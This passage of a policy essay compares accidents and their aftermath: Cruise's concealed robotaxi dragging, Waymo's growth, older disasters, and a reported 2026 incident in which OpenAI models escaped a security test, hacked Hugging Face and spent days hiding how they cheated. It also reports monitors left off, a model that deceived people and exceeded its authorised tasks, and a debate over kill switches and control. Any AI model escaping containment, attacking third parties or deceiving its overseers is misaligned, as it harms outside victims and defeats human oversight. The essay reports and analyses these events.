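The first reason might have been enough for a short halt, because every Cruise robotaxi had the same flaw and any of them could have dragged the next person it hit. But NHTSA had the full video from the first afternoon, so it knew more than the DMV, and it opened an investigation on 16 October without stopping the cars. After the collision with the fire engine in August, the DMV had only asked Cruise for a smaller fleet. Its director was due at Cruise's offices on the morning after the October crash to discuss a larger fleet.

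By mid-October, DMV officials were telling Cruise that it had misled them. Koopman concludes that Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging was "arguably" the main reason it had to shut down its operations. This seems right, because Cruise could fix the software in weeks, but the DMV could no longer rely on what it said about the fix.

The formal penalties came over the next year:

- On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended the permits with immediate effect. Cruise stopped its driverless cars in other states that week.
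- On 2 November 2023 Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they behaved after a collision.
- In June 2024 the CPUC fined Cruise $112,500 for withholding information. Cruise had offered $75,000.
- On 30 September 2024 NHTSA announced a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports.
- On 14 November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. Under this deferred prosecution agreement, the Justice Department would drop the charge if the company kept to its terms for three years.

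The last of these is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding that there was no proof of intent. All three fines were for what Cruise had reported, not for hitting or dragging the woman. The company settled with her separately, for $8 million to $12 million according to press reports.

The fines came to about $2.1 million. Cruise lost about $2.7 billion in 2023, which is about the amount of the fines every seven hours. The damage to the company came from the time its cars spent off the road. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left, and in December Cruise cut 24% of its staff.

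### General Motors stops paying

GM bought Cruise in 2016 and had spent more than $10 billion on it by the end of 2024. In 2021, GM told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, but Cruise's revenue in 2023 was about $100 million. Its loss that year equaled roughly a quarter of GM's net profit. California suspended Cruise's permit on the same day that GM presented its quarterly results to Wall Street (Fortune, 2024).

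GM kept funding Cruise at first. It put in another $850 million in June 2024, and Cruise went back to testing with safety drivers in Arizona and Texas, but Cruise never reopened its driverless taxi service. On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxis and move Cruise's engineers to work on driver assistance for the cars it sells to the public. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. GM blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and its chief executive, Mary Barra, said that running a taxi fleet was not GM's core business.

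A company has reasons to prefer that explanation to one about its own misconduct. But Ford and Volkswagen had made the same decision without a scandal. They closed Argo AI, their joint self-driving company, in October 2022, also because profits looked too distant. GM might well have given up on Cruise eventually even without the crash.

The crash made this much more likely, though. At the time, Cruise was carrying paying passengers and planning to open in more cities. By December 2024, it had gone 14 months without fares, while Waymo had expanded. GM gave competition as a reason for leaving, but that competition was partly a result of Cruise's absence.

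### Waymo's growth

Waymo kept its permits when the DMV suspended Cruise. In March 2024, five months after the crash, the CPUC let it extend its paid service to Los Angeles and to the suburbs south of San Francisco, again over the objections of local governments.

By September 2026, Waymo was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October, it announced almost 250 square miles of new territory within a week, most of it in California, with additions in Los Angeles, San Diego, the Bay Area, Nashville and Orlando (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the fleet has roughly 4,000 cars and that the company hopes to double it by the end of 2026.

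State data give the most reliable count of rides. Waymo completed 1,528,823 in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). No national figure is as reliable, but we can guess at one from the size of the fleet. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates that nearly 60% of Waymo's cars are in California. If cars elsewhere were just as busy, the national total would be about 600,000 rides a week, or 2.6 million a month, well below the 4 million in Herger's title. Cars in newer cities are probably less busy, so even this guess may be too high.

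Waymo still loses money, and it drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other ventures lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million (Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). The division is losing money faster than Cruise did in 2023, but Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, makes more than $100 billion a year in profit and can afford the losses far more easily than GM could.

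Waymo's researchers compared its cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. They found that in 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. The comparison may be biased, because the researchers work for the company and had to estimate the human rate from police records, which miss many minor crashes. But the gap is too large for this to explain all of it. The study covers too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people, because human drivers in the United States average about 80 million miles per death.

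### Waymo's own incidents

Waymo has had problems since. In 2025 its cars repeatedly and illegally passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Austin's school district counted about 20 cases. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and in December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars to update their software. The district reported that some cars kept passing buses after the update, and in January 2026 the NTSB, which had investigated the Tempe crash, began its own inquiry.

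On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said it had programmed the cars to request confirmation from remote staff at some junctions where the lights were out, and that so many requests came at once that the staff could not keep up. Koopman's advice to wait for a human would have kept the Cruise car from dragging the woman, but the same kind of caution blocked roads during this emergency. A rule that made cars wait only after a collision would avoid most of this disruption.

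The incident most similar to Cruise's happened on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that the company had called emergency services and contacted NHTSA the same day. NHTSA opened an investigation, but Waymo kept operating.

### The rules since 2023

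The federal government has mostly moved towards looser rules. In April 2025 NHTSA required companies to report fewer minor crashes and made it easier for American-made vehicles to get exemptions from its standards. A House subcommittee took up a new SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026, more than eight years after the House passed the first one. The new bill would let a company put as many as 90,000 exempt cars on the road each year, up from 2,500, but would also require the company to set out the evidence that they are safe.

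California tightened its rules slightly. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to send the company a notice, which it must pass on to the DMV. Before that, officers couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver to receive it. Complaints about traffic in San Francisco prompted the law as much as the crash did.

### Why the shock stayed with one firm

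AAA's surveys found no national rise in fear of self-driving cars after the Cruise accident. The share of Americans afraid to ride in one was 68% in early 2023, 66% in early 2024 and 61% in early 2025. Alarm about Cruise could easily have spread to Waymo, whose cars looked similar and drove the same streets, and there was some hostility. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set fire to an empty Waymo car.

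The most likely reason is that the scandal was about Cruise's honesty. Leaving the dragging out of its reports mainly gave people a reason to distrust Cruise, whereas the dragging itself might have suggested that all robotaxis are dangerous. If Cruise had disclosed the dragging on the first morning, it might have kept its permit, and officials might have spent that autumn asking whether Waymo's cars could do the same.

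California's permit system also helped limit the damage to Cruise. The DMV licenses each company separately, so it could stop Cruise without deciding anything about Waymo. The defect was in Cruise's software and map, which no rival used. Waymo may have gained from the crash, because it then had the city's driverless taxi market almost to itself.

Luck also played a part, since the woman lived and a human driver had hit her first. Koopman warns that the wrong accident, if handled badly, could threaten the whole industry. That danger has probably grown since 2023, because Waymo now owns so many of the country's robotaxis. If a state suspended Waymo's permit, most robotaxi service there would stop.

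## OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and its first five months

In July 2026, AI models built by OpenAI left their test environment during a security evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The models copied some private data, but nobody was hurt and the break-in did little lasting damage, so it counts as a near miss. Many people who work on AI risk call it a warning shot, meaning a visible, limited failure that shows a larger danger is real.

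Five months is too short a time to judge the effect on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The federal order on crash reports came more than three years after the Tempe crash. Within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, however, OpenAI changed how it trains and tests models. Congress held a hearing and produced several bills but passed none. Some of the strongest political reactions came only in September, after a researcher at another company resigned.

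### Disclosure

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it did not know whose system it was. Three days later, OpenAI staff traced an alarm on their own network to the company's models, and on 20 July they linked the models to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident the next day and called it "unprecedented". A week later it added that the models had also got into four accounts on other services.

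OpenAI volunteered that its models were responsible, whereas Cruise had kept quiet about the worst part of its crash. But Hugging Face had already gone to the police, so OpenAI could expect an investigation. Its disclosure is therefore weak evidence of what an AI company would do about a break-in that no victim had noticed.

American law may not have required OpenAI to report anything. California, New York and Illinois make AI companies report a "critical safety incident", which all three define in the same way. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual physical harm or damage. The fourth has three conditions:

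- The model used deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- This did not happen in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.
- The incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) doubts that the break-in met all three conditions. It also objects to the rule's logic, because officials often need a report to find out whether the conditions apply. Later evidence strengthened the case that the incident met the first condition. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped investigate the incident, told senators in September that the models had spent days trying to hide how they had cheated. Whether the incident met the third condition is still debatable. European law was stricter, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch,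 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable there, though future ones may not be.

### The first bills

Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026) describes its terms. The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally to models that took at least $100 million of computing to develop. These companies would have to report serious safety incidents and be able to shut down, suspend or slow their most advanced models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so if, for example:

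- a model tried to hide its abilities or evade a shutdown
- an incident killed at least 10 people
- an incident caused at least $100 million in economic damage
- a developer otherwise lost control of a model

A company that broke the law could be fined up to $20 million a day. For comparison, experts estimated that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the break-in.

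The Hugging Face incident would probably have met the last of these triggers. But the government could not have used the power in time, because OpenAI did not know until 20 July that its models had attacked anyone. The requirement to report incidents might have mattered more than the switch.

Six House members from both parties proposed a different bill the same week. According to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), it would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for security audits by independent auditors approved by the Commerce Department.

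As in 1938 and 1962, at least one proposal already existed. Before the disclosure, Senator Mark Warner had proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing, and he now cited the incident in support. The Trump administration had also begun to intervene. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models, and it persuaded OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models later involved in the break-in. Other countries had noticed these interventions, and in the week that Lieu and Moran proposed their kill switch, Secretary of State Marco Rubio was telling American diplomats to push back against talk of an American "kill switch" over foreign users' AI.

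### What OpenAI paused

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this part of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused development over safety, and that its new safeguards would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training.

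The incident was only one reason for the safeguards, which OpenAI told reporters were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had also rated the hacking abilities of an unreleased model called Astra as "Critical", the level at which its own policy required it to stop and add protections. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI would probably have had to pause in 2026 anyway. The incident may have made the pause earlier or the new rules stricter.

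OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with a technical report, called the incident a "warning shot" and admitted that the company had missed earlier signs. In late May, staff had seen models reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that when a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, the staff on duty let the test continue. After a related failure in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted its tests because the people in charge of the repair did not know what their colleagues had seen in May.

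OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not used it on these tests. The company estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. It now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. Staff have 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is a false alarm; otherwise, they are expected to stop the activity. Forlini notes that a model's written reasoning does not always reveal its real aims.

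In the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. These admissions make it harder to blame the incident on one careless company. The incident may have prompted the admissions, either by leading the other companies to search their own records or by making it easier to confess.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals people intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

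This is the most likely case so far of the incident changing a product. The "Critical" rating was about hacking ability, but OpenAI shelved the model over its behaviour, and the company had tightened its standards for behaviour after July. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Still, customers waited only about a month longer for an Astra model.

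### September in Washington

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation. He said that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites Semafor's report that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, mainly because of Coxon's warning. People close to the talks thought the bill was the only realistic chance of a law before the November elections, but the elections took place without one.

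Two days after the resignation, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI and sent the company 16 questions to answer by 1 October. He called it reckless to have continued testing after staff detected the behaviour, according to Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026). The same day, Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) suggests that the senators were also responding to Coxon. That week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a regulator had set safety rules.

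It is therefore hard to say how much of the September activity the break-in caused. Hawley and Van Hollen both cited it, but they wrote two months after it happened. By the time of the resignation, the break-in had already given people a concrete example of what Coxon was worried about, and either event might have had less effect without the other.

Some of the demand for rules came from AI companies. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI safety law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). On 9 September it wrote to members of Congress urging them to pass mandatory national rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called for companies to moderate the pace of development. President Trump rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans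 Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). He conceded that the government could add guardrails, but blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject.

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes the argument over China that followed. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, feared that China would not slow down if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, found it implausible that a government that tightly controls the internet would let AI systems run loose in its own economy. Gallego's point shows that China has its own reasons to restrict AI, but not whether those restrictions would slow Chinese companies as much as American ones.

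Hawley wanted AI companies to pay for the damage their systems cause. The law professor Paul Ohm told the senators that existing laws on negligence and faulty products might apply. He said criminal laws, however, usually depend on a person's intent, which is hard to establish when software acts by itself. For injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, he suggested strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was not careless. The break-in at Hugging Face caused none of these, so even that rule might not have covered it.

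The courts may act first. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's law against unauthorised computer access. The group asked for an order to keep OpenAI's models out of other people's systems, rather than for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company in August.

### Voluntary promises and unfinished bills

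On the day of that lawsuit, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, a set of voluntary commitments. Arnold & Porter (November 2026), in *What's In A Name?*, explain that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Two months later, Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that under the accord Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month after that.

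The House audit bill of July would have made audits compulsory. The Accord gives the public some of the same protection sooner, but it is only a promise. The companies also have to choose their auditors before the standards exist.

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI, and none was law. Transformer (December 2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in other ways:

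| Bill | Main difference | Would it have covered the July tests? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Perhaps, if the evaluations included unreleased models |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Mostly not |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against others | Probably |

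The last column is an inference from the bills' main features. OpenAI has said that the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype it never intended to release. A rule that applies only at release would not have covered it, and neither would Warner's proposal for government testing before release. The SAFE AI Act fits the incident best, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so they would apply from about July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

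Any of these bills left unfinished when the old Congress ends in early January expires, whatever the result of the November elections. The AV START Act on self-driving cars expired that way in 2019. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills, but they have to start from the beginning. Before the elections, House Democrats were planning to create a special committee on AI with subpoena power if they won the chamber. Some Democrats on existing committees were likely to resist it because it would take over part of their work.

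California moved faster, and by mid-September Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two laws, one to designate independent organisations that assess frontier models and one to register AI auditors. The legislature had been considering both since early 2025, so the incident can at most have helped them pass. Their key dates are in January 2028 and January 2029.

### Whether the public changed its mind

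Polls taken after July show that most Americans want AI to slow down. The Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a survey from late September in which about eight in ten also said it was highly important that the government keep AI under human control. Polls from before July had much the same results, so these surveys are little evidence that the break-in changed public opinion.

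*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) found in late June that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. The figure had already risen from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, three years before the incident. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey from around the start of June in which 27% of voters thought human extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

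Small differences in wording greatly affect the results of these polls. In mid-September, CBS News and YouGov found that 55% of Americans wanted AI companies to stop or slow down. About a week later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the figure at 77%, but its question added "until their safety can be evaluated", which made it easier to agree with. A fair comparison requires asking the same question before and after July.

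Quinnipiac has one. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. YouGov (2026) and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provide others:

| | Before the incident | After the incident |
|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too fast (YouGov) | 71% in May | 71% in October |
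| – Democrats | 77% | 82% |
| – Independents | 69% | 74% |
| – Republicans | 68% | 59% |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 60% in December 2025 | 66% in October |
| AI is a top-five priority for the president and Congress (Navigator Research) | 7% in December 2025 | 11% in August, 16% in September, 21% in October |

The YouGov comparison is rough because the October poll covered only registered voters and included "don't know" answers, which do not appear in the May results. These differences could account for part of the change among Republicans, but another YouGov series also shows liberals and conservatives moving apart. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with that worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Democrats had begun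 to use Trump's resistance to regulation against Republicans in the election campaign, and voters often adjust their views to match their party's.

The clearest change is that the share of people who put AI among their top five issues tripled in the ten months from December to October. It had risen only four points by August, after the incident, and rose ten more in the next two months, when the news included Coxon's resignation, Amodei's call for a slower pace and the Senate hearing. The theory of focusing events would predict a rise, but the timing again suggests that September's events contributed more than the incident did. Even in October, AI came far behind the cost of living, which 61% chose.

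The public also worries more about humans using AI to do harm than about AI doing harm by itself, as it did in July. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about human misuse, compared with 33% who were more concerned about AI acting alone.

### Investors

After Jesse Gelsinger's death, investors lost interest in gene therapy for years. Nothing like this seems to have happened to AI. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Share prices had recently fallen, and the Bank of England warned about AI companies' finances, but its concerns were debt, opaque deals and whether AI would earn the profits investors expected.

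Anthropic also continued preparing to sell shares to the public. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, October 2026) describes a securities filing in which the company reported how much of its code its AI model now writes. Anthropic would be unlikely to stress this if it thought investors had become afraid of AI that works without supervision. The filing does not show what price investors will pay, or whether that price would have been higher without the incident.

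They may have stayed calm partly because the incident threatened no company's income. Hugging Face recovered, OpenAI's products kept working, and customers had no reason to leave. The incident also showed that the models were very capable, which is what investors were paying for.

### A warning shot or an advertisement

Those who call the incident a warning shot argue that it did little harm but showed how a more capable model could do much more. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told the Senate that "next time, we may not be so lucky". He asked for independent evaluations throughout a model's development and stronger monitoring. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI went further and renewed a call for an international ban on superintelligent AI. In both versions of the argument, voluntary promises are not enough, because each company has a reason to cut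 its safety work when its competitors do.

A week after the disclosure, the law professor Kate Klonick drew a different lesson in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick 2026). She accepts that the incident was serious but objects to how OpenAI described it. The company wrote about models so capable and determined that they escaped, when it could have written about the safeguards it had switched off and a badly built test environment. Klonick thinks this worked as advertising at a time when OpenAI was preparing to sell shares. The remedy also helped the company, since it brought Hugging Face into a programme for using OpenAI's own security tools.

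Klonick uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its own products. The security expert Marcus Hutchins voiced a similar suspicion in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, calling the announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* responded to such reactions by arguing that few people seemed ready to face what the incident implied.

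The argument matters because each description suggests a different law. Congress should require a kill switch if the danger is an overpowering machine, but that would not fix the main problems if the danger is a company that cut corners. Klonick prefers compulsory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their models, liability for harm to outsiders and security standards for internal tests. Klonick also warns that a poor rule is hard to remove once companies have organised themselves around it, citing website cookie notices as an example.

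OpenAI's August report supports much of this, and the failures it describes are typical of an ordinary company in a hurry. The company had monitoring that would probably have caught the models but did not turn it on. Its staff saw warnings in May and June and carried on. OpenAI also found that the protections in its public products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems during the same kind of test.

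But Klonick's claim that the models escaped because "someone left the door open" is too simple. The models found previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, and OpenAI had tested the environment before using it. A better-run company would have noticed the escape sooner but might not have prevented it. The hype explanation also fits July better than the months that followed, when OpenAI took steps that would be expensive as publicity: it halted its largest training run, published a list of its own mistakes and withheld a finished model.

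The two sides want many of the same laws. Hobbhahn's independent evaluations resemble Klonick's audits, and the AI Kill Switch Act includes the incident reports that Klonick asks for. They disagree mainly about the power to shut a model down. That power would have done little in July, when the company did not know what its models were doing, but it could matter in a later incident noticed while it is still happening.

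## What decided the outcome in each case

The break-in at Hugging Face has so far changed one company's safety practice but no federal law. Older accidents have had more time to take effect, and their results ranged from the end of a technology to better CT scanners. The table compares them, with each accident's main effect in the last column.

| Accident | Deaths | Striking images | Prior trend | Ready substitute | Ready bill | Openness | Main change |
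|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R101, 1930 | 48 | The wreck | Britain was investing heavily | Flying boats, within a few years | None needed | Managers softened engineers' doubts | Technology: Britain stopped building airships |
| Hindenburg, 1937 | 36 | Film and a radio recording | Only Germany still carried passengers | Flying boats, on order | None | No known concealment | Technology: passenger flights ended |
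| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | About 105 | Few | Reform stalled since 1933 | Tablets of the same drug | Yes | One salesman talked only after going to jail | Law |
| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | Thousands of children harmed, mostly abroad | The children | Reform stalled | Other sedatives | Yes | Doctors did not have to tell patients it was experimental | Law |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 0 | Television news and a feature film | Reactor orders had collapsed | Surplus power stations | None | Company played it down | Safety practice |
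| Jaw implants, 1990 | Mainly injuries | Few | Implant patents kept pace with other devices | None for many other implants | None | Vitek blamed surgeons | Technology: fewer new implants |
| Gene therapy, 1999 | 1 | Few | Record number of trials, poor results | None for many patients | None | Researchers reported side effects late | Technology: funding fell |
| CT overdoses, 2009 | None known | Patients' hair loss | Doctors wanted sharper pictures | None for many scans | None | One hospital took 18 months to notice | Safety practice |
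| Uber, 2018 | 1 | Dashboard video | Costly programme, behind its rivals | Rivals' self-driving cars | Yes, to loosen the rules | No known concealment | One firm: Uber gave up its unit |
| Cruise, 2023 | 0 | Few | Fast expansion, heavy losses | Waymo's robotaxis | None | Most officials not told of the dragging | One firm: GM stopped funding Cruise |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 0 | None | Fast growth, a wary public | None | At least one proposal | Disclosed a day after making the link | Safety practice, so far |

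### The number of deaths

The number of deaths explains little about these outcomes. Nobody died in the Three Mile Island or Cruise robotaxi accidents, yet the first led to new federal rules and a private inspection body, and after the second GM gave up a business on which it had spent more than $10 billion. Striking images explain no more, since there were few of the elixir case and it still led to a new law.

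The death toll seems to matter more for laws, but having a bill already waiting seems to matter even more. Congress passed major laws soon after the elixir and thalidomide, which did the most harm of all the accidents in the table. But reformers had a stalled bill waiting both times, so either could be the reason. The Exxon Valdez oil spill helps separate the two because it killed wildlife rather than people, and Congress still passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year, after a long deadlock.

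Research on a wider range of disasters supports the same conclusion. In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland studied how American politics responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland found that disasters affecting more people did not necessarily put more pressure on politicians, according to Reda in *Birkland Book Shows the Potential for Turning Disaster into Good Public Policy*.

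Greater damage and more news coverage were both associated with greater attention, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*. An oil spill, for example, can cost billions of dollars and lead the news for weeks while directly affecting few people.

### Substitutes

The best guide to whether a technology disappeared is whether customers had an alternative to it. The passenger airship is the only technology in the table that died out, and the only one that a faster technology was about to replace completely. When customers could replace one firm's product but not the technology itself, the firm suffered and the industry continued. People in San Francisco could ride with Waymo instead of Cruise, and doctors could prescribe sulfanilamide as a tablet.

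American utilities had more power stations than they needed in 1979 and still ran their reactors for decades. A finished reactor earns money every day, so the surplus was a better reason to cancel a new one than to close an old one. By contrast, the British government scrapped its finished airship R100 because it would have cost more than £100,000 a year to fly and earned nothing.

Medical implants are an exception. Many patients had no alternative to a heart valve or an artificial hip, but invention in implants fell by about a third. The outcome depended partly on DuPont and other suppliers, which had far larger markets for their materials. Gene therapy suffered similarly. Patients with an inherited disease often had no other treatment, but investors could put their money into other kinds of medicine. An industry can therefore shrink while its customers still need it, if the companies that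 supply or finance it have better options.

### The prior trend

Most of the accidents pushed an industry further in the direction it was already going. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, and Uber's self-driving unit was losing money and falling behind before the Tempe crash. Both drug laws began as bills that reformers had written before the poisonings.

For the jaw implants and the CT overdoses, Galasso and Luo had similar fields for comparison, so they could measure how patenting changed. Implant patents fell well below the expected level after 1990, and radiation safety patents rose well above it after the overdoses. Most of the other accidents have no such comparison, so a historian who finds a decline that began before the accident may attribute too much of what followed to that decline.

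It is also easy to choose the trend after the fact. In 1999 researchers started a record number of gene therapy trials, although an official panel had warned four years earlier that no trial had definitively shown that a treatment worked. Because the field then stalled, the panel's warning seems to describe the true trend. If the field had flourished, people would probably cite the number of trials instead.

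### Honesty with regulators

Cruise and the University of Pennsylvania both failed to tell regulators important bad news, and both lost permission to continue. Uber's self-driving unit did not survive, even though investigators did not accuse the company of hiding the facts of its crash. Vitek would probably have failed however it behaved, because its jaw implants fell apart.

Honesty has more to do with which companies face the consequences of an accident. Cruise's silence gave officials a reason to distrust Cruise in particular, and Waymo kept its permits. But a company that admits a problem its competitors share can spread the consequences to them, as OpenAI's disclosure may have done. Anthropic and Meta soon admitted that their models had also broken into real systems, and the bills in Congress would cover all the leading developers.

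Companies in older industries show the same mixed pattern. *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting* (Mowl, 2005), a student paper from MIT, summarises Birkland and Nath's study of three such companies. The restaurant chain Jack in the Box responded badly at first when its customers caught E. coli. It recovered after it recalled its meat, paid victims' medical bills and raised its standards, though it still put some of the blame on another company and on weak federal guidelines.

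The airline ValuJet had ignored safety warnings before one of its planes crashed, and it collapsed afterwards. Exxon survived the Alaska oil spill even though it blamed first the ice and then the ship's captain. ValuJet was small and had many competitors, so its size may have mattered as much as its conduct.

### The de Havilland Comet

The Comet, a British aircraft, tests these explanations on a case from outside the table. It was the first jet airliner, and the state airline BOAC began flying passengers in it on 2 May 1952. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a history by the American aviation regulator, describes three crashes in which the aircraft broke up in the air:

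- On 2 May 1953 a Comet crashed in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing 43 people.
- On 10 January 1954 another fell into the sea off the Italian island of Elba, killing 35.
- On 8 April 1954 another crashed into the sea near Naples, killing 21.

BOAC stopped flying its Comets after the Elba crash. The manufacturer, de Havilland, modified every part it thought might have failed, but did not suspect the cabin walls. Flights resumed on 23 March, and the Naples crash came 16 days later. The British government then withdrew the Comet's certificate.

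Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water. They repeatedly pumped extra water into the cabin and let the pressure fall again to simulate flights. With air, the cabin would have burst violently, but water hardly compresses, so they could repair the fuselage and continue. This Comet had already made 1,230 flights. After about 1,830 more simulated flights, the metal gave way at the corner of a window. Searchers then recovered a piece of the Elba aircraft that showed the same kind of damage, called metal fatigue.

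De Havilland's fatigue test overstated how long the Comet's cabin would last in service. The test cabin lasted 16,000 cycles, well above the 10,000 flights the company expected of a Comet. But engineers had earlier pressurised it to twice the normal level, which made the metal at its window corners more resistant to fatigue. The cabins in service had not had this treatment, and the Elba aircraft broke up after 1,290 flights.

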